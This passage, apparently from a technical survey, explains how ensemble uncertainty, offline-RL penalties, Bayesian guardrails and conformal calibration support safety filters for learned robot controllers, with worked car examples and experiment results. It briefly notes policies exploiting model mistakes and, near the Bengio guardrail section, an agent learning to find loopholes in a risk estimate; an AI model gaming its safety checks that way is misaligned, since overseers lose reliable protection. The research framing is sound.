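The second term penalises errors, especially when σ is small, and the first stops the network from lowering the loss by predicting a huge σ. If the network is typically off by 2 centimetres, the loss is 2.00 for a σ of 1, 1.19 for a σ of 2 and 1.51 for a σ of 4. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the error. With plenty of data and a good fit, the remaining error is noise, so σ estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

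The members of an ensemble start from different random weights, and engineers often train each one on a different random resample of the data. Where data are plentiful, training pushes every member towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, it constrains their predictions less, so these depend more on the starting weights and other random parts of training. The members may still agree there and be wrong, because networks with the same design and nearly the same data can make the same mistake.

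A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all its weights, but this distribution is impossible to compute exactly for large networks. Ensembles are a newer substitute that takes less computation. In the 2010s many researchers approximated the distribution with dropout, switching off random neurons and measuring how much repeated predictions for the same input varied. Dropout needs only one network, but ensembles have become the usual choice for learned models of motion.

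### Separating ignorance from noise

If the filter picks a member at random and then draws an outcome from its prediction, the variance of the result is

total variance = average of the σ² + variance of the μ

The average of the networks' variances estimates noise, and the variance of their means measures disagreement. Suppose three networks predict how many centimetres the car will drift sideways. On loose gravel, which the car has often crossed, they predict means of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 with a σ of 2 each. The average variance is 4 and the variance of the means is about 0.007. In a rectangle that the car never entered during training, they predict means of 1, 5 and 9 with a σ of 0.5 each. The average variance is 0.25 and the variance of the means is about 10.67. A filter that used only the average variance would rate the rectangle safer than the gravel.

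The variance of the means would be enough to separate these two cases, but it ignores any disagreement about σ. It also treats a gap of 1 centimetre the same way whether the noise is 10 centimetres or a tenth of one. Seo and colleagues use the Jensen-Rényi divergence instead, which compares whole distributions:

D = H(average of the members' distributions) − average of H(each member's distribution)

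H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, H(p) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx, which measures how spread out a distribution is. This order was chosen because it has an exact formula for Gaussian predictions and needs no random sampling. If all members make the same prediction, averaging changes nothing and D is 0. If K equally wide predictions don't overlap at all, D is ln K. In the example, D is 0.0008 on the gravel and 1.10, or ln 3, in the rectangle.

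This measure also has weaknesses. D hardly grows once the predictions stop overlapping, so disagreements of 8 and 80 centimetres can give nearly the same value. The order-2 version can also fall below zero. If two members predict the same mean but one has a σ of 1 and the other a σ of 10, D is −0.09, which is lower than for perfect agreement, so a filter with a threshold on D would accept the prediction.

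### Making uncertain actions less rewarding

Offline reinforcement learning trains a task policy entirely from recordings. A common method learns a model from the recordings and lets the policy practise inside it, where the policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward r of each simulated step:

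penalised reward = r − λ · u

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ scales the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is high enough, a policy will score at least as well in reality as in the penalised model. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theory requires λ to be 99 times the largest possible reward, so an error estimate of 0.01 cancels almost all the reward a step can bring.

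No one knows how to compute such a u for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues use the largest σ predicted by any member and choose λ by hand. This σ estimates noise rather than disagreement, so in the car example the penalty would be four times as high on the gravel as in the rectangle. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate has no theoretical guarantee but find it accurate enough in practice. Later versions often use disagreement instead, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, describes as now typical of MOPO-style methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a penalty on epistemic uncertainty to policies for real robots.

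The penalty improved the average score on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets from simulated running robots. In a harder test, the policy had to learn to make a four-legged robot run at a 30-degree angle, using recordings of it running straight ahead. The policy scored 2,531 with the penalty, compared with 14 for a similar method without one and 2,312 for the best recorded run. These scores measure rewards, not accidents, and the policy can still choose a risky action if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

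### Ending the imagined run

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a graded penalty. It divides all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. A simulated run that reaches an unknown pair moves immediately to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which brings a large negative reward at every step. In the example of the car that seemed to reappear in a safe spot after driving into the rectangle, the run would enter HALT before the false reappearance could make driving toward the rectangle look safe.

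A pair is known if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the real ones. The theorem applies to this definition. In practice, the algorithm calls a pair unknown if the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. In the car example, the largest gap is 0.2 centimetres on the gravel and 8 centimetres in the rectangle, so a threshold of 1 centimetre would separate them.

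According to the theorem, a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its real value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², apart from errors about the starting state. Here R is the largest reward, γ the discount factor and α the model error. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 1%, the bound is 198. Values range only from −100 to 100, so this bound rules out almost nothing. For α = 0.01% the bound is a useful 1.98, but few learned models are that accurate even near their data.

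MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty for uncertainty is better than a cutoff because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. That helps when the aim is a high score, but a cutoff is a better model for a safety filter because one of those steps could cause a crash.

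### Requiring every plausible model to predict safety

MOPO and MOReL learn from a fixed set of recordings, but a machine that collects its own data needs to stay safe while doing so. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) limits the total safety penalties a policy may accumulate, such as one point per collision. The algorithm may try a policy only if its expected total stays within the limit under every plausible model of the motion. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that visits the states where the model is most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, so more policies become permitted. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches from exploring to earning rewards.

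Suppose the budget is 25, and five models predict costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 30 for a new policy. The average of 10 is well within the budget, but ActSafe rejects the policy because one model predicts 30.

For Gaussian-process models, As and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy ActSafe tries stays within the budget. The proof, like SafeOpt's, requires a safe starting point and a known limit on the norm of the true function. The guarantee covers expected cost, so a single run of a permitted policy can still exceed the budget. In simulations of a pendulum and of a cart balancing a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model did incur them, although it later earned higher rewards.

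For tasks with camera images, the plausible models are the members of an ensemble, and As and colleagues approximate the worst case with methods from MOPO. The proof no longer applies. Networks with random initial weights can't keep the robot safe, so they let it collect 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, before safety counts. Afterwards, ActSafe violated its constraints much less than the competing methods in simulated navigation tasks. On a real robot, someone would have to supervise those first 200,000 steps.

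### UPSi: staying where the ensemble agrees

A safety filter can also forbid uncertain actions regardless of their expected reward. UNISafe does this for filters that work from images. UPSi does it for machines with a few measured state variables (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*).

At every step, UPSi looks for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the task policy's proposal. As in Koller and colleagues' method, the plan must respect the safety limits and end where a known backup policy can take over. UPSi uses an ensemble instead of a Gaussian process, and it also requires the whole plan to stay where the ensemble's members agree closely enough.

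To measure agreement, UPSi first combines the members' predictions, giving more weight to those with a smaller σ. For a single state variable, the combined noise variance s² is 1 divided by the average of 1/σ². The disagreement d² is the average squared distance of the members' means from the combined mean. The certainty score is then

certainty = s² / (s² + d²)

When there are several variables, UPSi averages this score over them. The score is close to 1 when noise dominates and close to 0 when disagreement does. In the car example it is 0.998 on the gravel and 0.02 in the rectangle. A threshold of 0.9 limits the disagreement d to at most a third of the noise s.

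Because the score is a ratio, the members may disagree more where the noise is larger. With noise of 2 centimetres they may differ by 0.67 centimetres, and with noise of 0.2 centimetres by only 0.07. Overestimating the noise therefore enlarges the certain set, although it also widens the predicted spread of outcomes.

UPSi then computes a reachable set for each step of the plan, a region that contains every state the machine could be in. These regions are ellipsoids that grow from step to step, like those of Koller and colleagues, and the ensemble's combined prediction sets their centres. Koller and colleagues also widened each region for epistemic uncertainty, whereas UPSi allows only for noise and approximation errors and relies on the certain set to keep epistemic uncertainty negligible.

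### What UPSi's theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that the computed regions contain all possible states if the noise is bounded, the motion is smooth, and two assumptions about the ensemble hold inside the certain set. The ensemble must be a consistent estimator, which here means that no member underestimates the noise, and an unbiased one, which means that its average prediction matches the real average. Frauenknecht and colleagues write that engineers can enforce consistency through the initial variance estimates, and that a large enough network will typically be unbiased.

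The second assumption matters most. UPSi defines the certain set by agreement among the ensemble members, so the theorem assumes that their predictions are right on average when they agree. This fails on the slippery floor, where the car now covers 7.5 centimetres per control step. Every member was trained on the old floor and predicts 5 centimetres, so the members still agree and the certainty score stays high. After ten steps, the centre of the predicted region is 25 centimetres behind the car.

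### UPSi in simulation

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the reachable sets on a simulated cart and pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 runs and gave the algorithm the correct limits on noise and smoothness. In all 100,000 simulated trajectories, the state stayed inside the predicted regions. This supports the theorem in a case where the setup nearly guarantees its assumptions.

The next experiments used UPSi to protect a task policy while it learned on three simulated machines, with eight repetitions on each. They compared UPSi with XMPSC, a filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certain set.

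| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Nominal probability level of UPSi's regions | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

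UPSi led to substantially fewer safety violations than XMPSC, especially on the cart and the drone, and the task policies performed about as well with UPSi as without a filter. UPSi changed more actions than XMPSC, but many of those changes may have been small, because it always looks for the closest acceptable action. The two filters differ in other ways, such as their planning software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the certain set.

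The tests use a simpler version than the theorem does. It checks only the centre of each region for certainty and lets the region grow more slowly. If noise can push the car up to 1 centimetre per step and nothing corrects the drift, a worst-case region extends 10 centimetres after ten steps. The simplified calculation adds variances instead, which gives 3.2 centimetres. That is reasonable for independent random pushes, but it doesn't cover the worst case.

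The table's second row shows how far the tests were from a worst-case setting. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest a probability level of 99% as an example, but chose 40% for the drone after searching over settings. Even with perfect noise estimates, a 40% region would miss the actual state more often than not. If UPSi finds no new plan, it continues with the last valid one, and once that runs out, it lets the task policy's action through unchecked. The results are good evidence that the design helps in practice, but its formal guarantee has not yet protected a machine. UPSi also couldn't run in real time for the drone, where each plan takes at least 10 seconds to compute.

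### Trusting the most alarming plausible theory

Ensembles usually weight their members equally, however well each one explains the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead weights theories by their plausibility. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and its posterior probability is proportional to that prior times the probability the theory assigned to the observed data. The goal is a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high.

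Suppose three theories about a floor remain. Theory A has a posterior of 70% and predicts a 1% chance that the car's next action will cause a crash. Theory B has a posterior of 25% and predicts 30%, and theory C has a posterior of 5% and predicts 90%. The weighted average is 12.7%, which is far too low if C is true. Using the highest prediction would be safe, but then any far-fetched theory could block every action.

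For independent observations from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then choose the theory with the highest product. The products for A, B and C are 0.007, 0.075 and 0.045, so they would choose B and estimate the risk at 30%. They prove that after enough observations, the chosen theory's estimate is at least the true probability of harm, because the posterior of the true theory approaches 100%. However, the theorem gives no number of observations that would be enough. If C is true, 30% is still too low at this stage.

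An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. The true theory's posterior probability may then never approach 100%, but it is unlikely to fall close to zero. Its reciprocal doesn't increase on average as data arrive, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. For a prior of one third and a δ of 5%, this lower bound is about 1.7%.

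The guardrail for dependent data considers theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more plausible ones. The risk estimate is the highest harm probability among the kept theories. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept and the estimate is never too low. An α of 10% would keep A and B but drop C, giving an estimate of 30%. In this example, the guarantee requires an α below 1.7%, which keeps C and raises the estimate to 90%.

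Like SafeOpt's bound, this one holds for all times and actions simultaneously, and it still holds under a policy-induced shift. It covers a dynamics shift only if the prior includes the true theory, with the change as part of it. For example, if every theory in the prior assumes that the floor's friction is constant, the guardrail offers no protection when the floor becomes slippery.

### The exploding bandit

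Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so a computer can easily update the probability of each. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, but this conflicts with safety because the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

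The results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail kept few theories, rarely rejected an action and often let the machine explode. With α near 0, it prevented most explosions but rejected almost everything, so the agent earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail using the weighted average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the other rule with a low α.

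The theorem requires an α at the cautious end of this range, below about 0.00005 for a prior of 1 in 1,024 and a δ of 5%. Larger values can still work, and the estimates were too low much less often than the theorem allows. But with a large α, the estimates were usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, where such errors mattered most.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly if it allowed too much risk per action. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

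### From 1,024 theories to a real machine

The bound requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit the data best overall. Such a theory can predict ordinary driving almost perfectly and still be wrong about rare crashes. Adding more theories makes including the true one more likely, but it usually lowers each theory's prior. The guardrail then needs a smaller α, so it considers a larger number of theories that predict harm and refuses more safe actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations by a human mentor could limit it.

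The posterior is also hard to compute. A detailed theory of the world is too large to write down, let alone compare with every alternative, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the posterior and search for alarming theories. An ensemble is a very crude version of this approach. ActSafe requires every ensemble member to predict safety, which applies the same worst-case rule to a few equally weighted theories, none of which is likely to be exactly true.

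Neural-network estimates would bring back the errors that the bound was meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for these errors, and how to make sure the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

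## What does conformal calibration of a filter's threshold guarantee?

Conformal prediction sets a filter's threshold so that its error rate stays below a chosen level on average, even if the model behind the filter is poor. It doesn't require a bound on a function's norm or an ensemble that is right whenever its members agree. It does require exchangeability, which means the held-out cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and situations, a filter can satisfy it and still miss most hazards of one rare kind. The threshold limits misses if the held-out cases are hazards, but only false alarms if they are familiar data.

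### The rank argument

Suppose a classifier gives every proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1, and the filter refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. The car's engineers have 99 recorded hazards kept out of training, and they want the filter to miss at most 5% of new ones. They sort the 99 scores and set the threshold at the fifth lowest. If the lowest five are 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.52, the threshold is 0.52.

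A new hazard brings the total to 100. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It is below 0.52 only if it is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only lower that probability.

With n held-out hazards and a level δ, the threshold τ is the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. Then

P(new hazard scores below τ) ≤ k / (n + 1) ≤ δ

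Since k must be at least 1, the engineers need at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, which is 19 for a level δ of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to driver warnings and robot grasping. They proved that no warning rule based on the order of the scores can avoid this requirement. With n hazards and a level δ, any such rule must raise a false alarm in at least 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe situations, which is half of them for nine hazards and a level of 5%. In practice, they found that about 30 hazards were enough for a useful warning system at 5%.

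The guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad. If the classifier produced random numbers, the filter would still miss at most 5% of hazards, the limit the engineers set, because it would refuse about 95% of all actions. A bad classifier therefore makes the filter refuse more safe actions than necessary.

The classifier must be finished before anyone uses the 99 hazards. If it had trained on them, it might have memorised them and scored each one 0.99. The threshold would then be 0.99, and the filter would accept a new hazard that scored 0.7.

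The conformal level limits the share of hazards that the filter misses, but it doesn't limit the number of accidents per hour. If a task policy proposes ten times as many hazards and the miss rate stays the same, ten times as many get past the filter.

### Hazards or familiar data

UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' filter that treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, also has a conformal threshold. Because there are no recordings of the dangers missing from the data, Seo and colleagues calibrate on familiar transitions. The rank argument therefore starts from the other end of the sorted calibration scores.

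| | Calibration on hazards | Calibration on familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Danger | Uncertainty |
| Held-out cases | 99 hazards | 99 familiar transitions |
| Threshold for a 5% level | 5th smallest score | 95th smallest score |
| Error with a probability of at most 5% | The filter accepts a new hazard | The filter flags a new familiar transition |
| Error without any limit | Refusing safe actions | Accepting unfamiliar dangers |

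The two are easy to confuse because the same theorem gives both a "95% guarantee." On the slippery floor, where the ensemble's members make the same wrong prediction, the uncertainty check could miss every hazard while its false-alarm guarantee still held.

Seo and colleagues are clear that their guarantee limits false alarms. But the rarity of values above the threshold in familiar data does not justify their further claim that a transition with such a value can be reliably classified as unfamiliar. If one transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the threshold flags all of those along with 5% of the familiar ones, about 98% of the flags are false.

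### One calibration set

The 5% in the worked example is an average over all the sets of 99 hazards that the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and the rate for that set may be higher than 5%.

The actual miss rate is the share of all possible hazards that score below the threshold. If the hazards are independent and scores don't tie, it follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, the same as the fifth smallest of 99 random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. The actual miss rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and nearly a 10% chance of exceeding 8%. With 999 hazards and the 50th smallest score, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

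Engineers who want more certainty about their own filter can lower the threshold. If they set it to the second smallest of the 99 scores, 0.38 in the example, the chance that the actual miss rate exceeds 5% is 3.9%.

This stronger guarantee requires fewer hazards than Luo and colleagues suggest. For a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence, an exact calculation gives 59 hazards if the threshold is the lowest score, about three times the 19 needed for the average guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that the number of hazards needed is proportional to 1/δ², and their formula gives about 600 for the same case. Their figure is higher because the formula comes from a general inequality that is loose for rare errors.

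The stronger guarantee matters more to a company with a large fleet than to an individual driver. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will never have more than one collision, so the average guarantee is enough for them. Across a fleet, failures of the warning system can be correlated. If every car uses the same unlucky threshold, they all have the higher miss rate. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between missed warnings in two real driving datasets, which is reassuring for those datasets, but low correlation isn't part of the guarantee.

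### Averages over situations

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it averages over kinds of hazard. Similarly, the car's intervals could reach about 90% coverage and still fail near the obstacle. A kind that makes up 1% of hazards appears about once among the 99 held-out ones. If the filter missed every hazard of that kind, the overall miss rate would rise by only one percentage point.

An experiment by Mootz and colleagues shows such a gap. A ball must roll through a simulated maze with a block at a random position. The filter takes as input the latent of a world model trained without safety labels. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filter at a level of 2% with 598 hazards, so the threshold was the 11th smallest of the hazards' scores. The filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, which is within the 2% level, but 15.3% of the hazards due to the block.

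The block was visible in the camera images, but the encoder had left it out of its output. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. A filter with a separate encoder, trained on safety labels, accepted 2.1% of all hazards and 2.9% of block hazards. The conformal guarantee was the same for both filters, so the engineers couldn't have used it to choose between them.

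*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews proofs that no method can usefully guarantee the 5% rate in every situation without assumptions. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the exact state of a new case almost never occurs in the data, and its outcome could differ sharply from those in neighbouring states. A method that guarantees coverage at every point must therefore produce prediction intervals of infinite average length at almost every point.

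The same reasoning applies to a filter. In a state without recordings, any action could be hazardous or safe, and both possibilities fit all the data. The filter can't distinguish them, so to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% if the action is hazardous, it has to refuse the action at least 95% of the time even if the action is safe.

A weaker aim is to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of hazards, without naming the groups in advance. One way is to set the overall limit to 0.5%, because a filter that missed more than 5% of such a group would miss more than 0.5% of all hazards. Calibration then needs at least 199 hazards instead of 19, and protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of hazards needs 1,999. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method improves on this crude solution.

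### Groups and local scales

Additional assumptions allow stronger guarantees. If the engineers name the groups in advance, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each, such as one for walls and one for blocks. Each group then needs at least 19 hazards of its own for a 5% level, which is hardest to achieve for rare groups. The filter also has to recognise which group a new case belongs to. In the maze, a filter that relied on the world model's latent couldn't have applied a separate threshold for blocks, because it couldn't detect them.

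Barber and colleagues also consider groups of similar cases, meaning all points within some distance of a centre. The data needed depends on the number of dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues' filter describes the car with 544 numbers. For that many dimensions, Barber and colleagues' theorem rules out anything better than the crude solution if there are 271 cases or fewer. Their positive result, for groups of at least 10%, would need roughly a million cases, ignoring an unspecified constant. Similarity in a large latent therefore helps little unless a few of its dimensions carry the relevant information.

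Another approach adapts the error margin to the situation. In ordinary conformal prediction for a numerical quantity, engineers rank the held-out prediction errors and use the one at the required rank as the margin everywhere. With locally scaled scores, they first divide each error by the model's estimate of the typical error size in that situation, so the margin becomes a multiple of that estimate.

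Scaling corrects error estimates that are ranked correctly but are too large or too small. For the model whose real errors were ten times its estimates everywhere, calibration would find the factor of ten from the data.

Scaling can make the margin less protective if the model reports less uncertainty where its errors are larger. Suppose typical errors are 10 centimetres on open floor and 30 beside the rectangle, the model estimates them as 3 and 1, and almost all calibration data come from open floor. Covering 95% of the open-floor errors takes a margin of about 20 centimetres, or 7 times the estimate. The same multiple gives only 7 centimetres beside the rectangle, where an unscaled margin would have been about 20. Average coverage still meets its target. Where calibration data are sparse, protection depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate, because conformal calibration has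 little evidence to correct it.

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several relaxed guarantees between these extremes, including one that requires the scores to follow a mixture distribution. Each either relies on an assumption about the data or provides less than coverage at every point.

### Time steps are not separate cases

So far each hazard has counted as a separate case, but robots record data in long runs. The car moves 5 centimetres per control step, so consecutive steps look almost alike. Thirty drives of 100 steps produce 3,000 scores, but these may hold little more information than 30 independent ones. The scores also aren't exchangeable, because shuffling the steps of a drive would noticeably change the sequence.

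The simplest remedy is to take one case from each run, as Mootz and colleagues did with their 598 hazards. Luo and colleagues likewise draw their calibration snippets from separate driving scenes. During use, a single drive can contain several hazards, but each can still be exchangeable with the calibration cases if it is like a random snippet from a random scene. The 5% then applies to each hazard, not to the whole drive. Over ten hazards, the chance of at least one miss is 40% if the misses are independent and can reach 50% if they aren't.

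To get a guarantee for a whole run, engineers can give each run a single score, such as its highest uncertainty. If the runs are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to them as it did to hazards. With 99 familiar runs, the threshold is the 95th smallest of their highest uncertainties, and the uncertainty in a new familiar run stays at or below it throughout with probability at least 95%.

Seo and colleagues found this too strict in practice. A single noisy estimate can determine a run's maximum and push the threshold so high that unfamiliar transitions fall below it. They therefore score each run by a high quantile of its uncertainties instead of the maximum. For a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, they used the 90th percentile within each run and a 90% level across runs. This guarantees that, with a probability of at least 90%, at least 90% of a new run's transitions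 stay below the threshold, which still allows ten false alarms in a run of 100 steps.

The sample size is now the number of runs, which was only 30 for Jenga, so the threshold was the 28th smallest run score. By the same calculation as for the 99 hazards, the actual share of familiar runs that meet the condition varies around an average of 90%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Seo and colleagues also stress that the guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole filter.

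Giving each run a single score handles dependence between time steps within a run, but the guarantee still requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. Weighted and robust conformal prediction allow some difference between the two, and adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold during operation.

### Calibrated safety chances

A filter could also output a probability, such as an 80% chance that a racing car will still be on the track in 100 frames. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) attach a conformal error bound to such predictions in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, using only camera images and no physical model.

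A neural network predicts the chance that a case is safe, and a standard correction fitted on held-out data brings its predictions closer to actual frequencies. Mao and colleagues then sort another held-out dataset by predicted chance and divide it into bins of equal size. They repeatedly draw random batches from each bin, with replacement, and compute the gap between each batch's average predicted chance and the share of its cases that were safe. The bin's error bound is the gap at the conformal rank when the gaps are sorted by size. If the prediction is 80% and the bound for its bin is 9 points, the reported interval is 71% to 89%.

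In simulation, the bounds contained the test errors 97.7% of the time for a racing car and 95.9% for a cart balancing a pole, against a target of 95%. The bounds averaged 9 points for the car and 4 for the cart. How informative the intervals are depends on the predictor. With a predictor that forecasts the racing car's future latents, the average interval width grew from 0.03 at 20 frames ahead to 0.41 at 200 frames.

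The theorem covers only averages over batches from a fixed bin. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of straights, where the car is safe 99% of the time, and hairpins, where it is safe 61% of the time. A predictor that predicts 80% for both is perfectly calibrated on average but 19 points too optimistic on hairpins. Resampling also hides how much data there is. Engineers could draw 10,000 batches from a bin of ten images and satisfy the formula, but learn only about those ten images. This matters less for Mao and colleagues, who used tens of thousands of held-out images, but their advice to use the intervals for individual predictions during operation still goes beyond what they prove.

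The follow-up, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* by Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), states that the guarantee applies to bin averages and that each calibration case comes from an independent trajectory. It adds a test on a small physical car that must stay in its lane, in which the bounds contained 98.5% of the errors.

The 2025 paper also addresses distorted images, which arise when a world model predicts far ahead. Before labelling such an image safe or unsafe, the network adjusts itself to give consistent answers for several altered copies of it. This cut the share of unsafe cases labelled safe from 53% to 7% on strongly distorted racing images, but only from 22% to 17% on the cart and pole. For trajectories unlike any in training, the method relies on the conformal intervals becoming wider. But each bin's bound is fixed in advance, so an unfamiliar situation gets a wider interval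 only if its prediction happens to fall into a bin with a larger bound.

### Verifying a whole safe region

Conformal prediction can also check a finished filter. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) start from a neural network that approximates the safety value function of a system with known equations. The network labels a region of states as safe. They draw N random states from that region, simulate a full run from each under the learned backup policy, and score each run by its worst safety margin. Each run counts as one case, so dependence between its time steps does not invalidate the conformal guarantee.

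If k of the N runs fail, the share of the region from which the backup policy stays safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. This is the law from the 99 hazards again: with N = 99 and k = 4, the unsafe share follows Beta(5, 95). To turn it into a guarantee, engineers choose a small β and find an ε for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the region is then unsafe. Lin and Bansal derive the same formula from scenario optimisation, an engineering method that certifies designs from random samples, and prove that split conformal prediction reduces to it in general.

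Lin and Bansal's main test has three simulated cars that must not collide, described by nine variables. In one region, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of it is safe. An earlier method could certify only regions without a single failed run. Allowing failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, but it enlarged the region by about 45%. They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes to correct its optimistic errors. For a rocket that has to land without entering forbidden zones, only the retrained network had a region that met a 99.99% safety target.

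Millions of runs are practical because the equations are known and crashes in a simulator do no damage. A filter for a bag of sweets has no such simulator, and runs inside its world model would repeat the model's mistakes. The percentage is also an average over random states, but a task policy does not visit states at random. If all the failures in the three-car example lay in the outermost 1% of the region, a policy that spent its time there would have a failure rate of about 2%, a hundred times the average.

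## Do calibrated filters prevent more failures, and how many safe actions do they refuse?

In most published tests, a calibrated uncertainty check or error margin reduced failures, often by a third or more, but it usually also left more tasks unfinished. The number of safe actions a filter refuses at a given miss rate depends strongly on the information it receives. In one maze experiment, a better encoder halved needless refusals without changing the permitted miss rate. Nearly all of these results come from simulation, and few of the experiments counted needless refusals directly.

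### Counting ignorance as failure

To make UNISafe count high ensemble disagreement as a failure, Seo and colleagues add a number u to the latent z. This number is the ensemble's disagreement about the latest transition, measured by the Jensen-Rényi divergence. The safety margin becomes

margin = min{ l(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where ε is the calibrated threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. In the earlier example, the disagreement was 0.0008 on the gravel and 1.10 in the rectangle. Suppose ε is 0.5, κ is 1 and the world model predicts a comfortable margin of 0.4 in both places. On the gravel the margin stays at 0.4, but in the rectangle it drops to −0.6.

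The value recursion then propagates the negative margin back to earlier states, as it did with falsely optimistic values before. Driving toward the rectangle gets a negative value while the car still has room to turn, so the backup policy learns to turn away. During operation, UNISafe refuses an action if the disagreement about it exceeds ε or if the predicted next state's value is too low.

The check has to examine the transition, because a hallucinated state, like the safe spot where the car reappeared, can look familiar. In the experiments of Seo and colleagues, a rival method that checked only whether the predicted latent was common labelled 44% of unsafe states as safe.

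Training a whole world model several times would take a lot of compute and, according to Seo and colleagues, be unstable. They instead train an ensemble of small separate networks to predict the trained world model's latents, using ten networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Disagreement among these networks is therefore an indirect measure of uncertainty, and they acknowledge that it may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

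### Two tests with the car

In the first test, the failure set was two strips along the edges of the floor, and the training data were 1,000 drives that never entered them. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with 500 held-out drives, then raised and lowered it by 0.3 to see how much its value mattered.

| Threshold | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 3% | 15% |
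| Calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 56% | 1% |

The calibrated threshold is clearly the best of the three. But its guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar drives, so the low figure for unsafe states is specific to this experiment and could be higher elsewhere.

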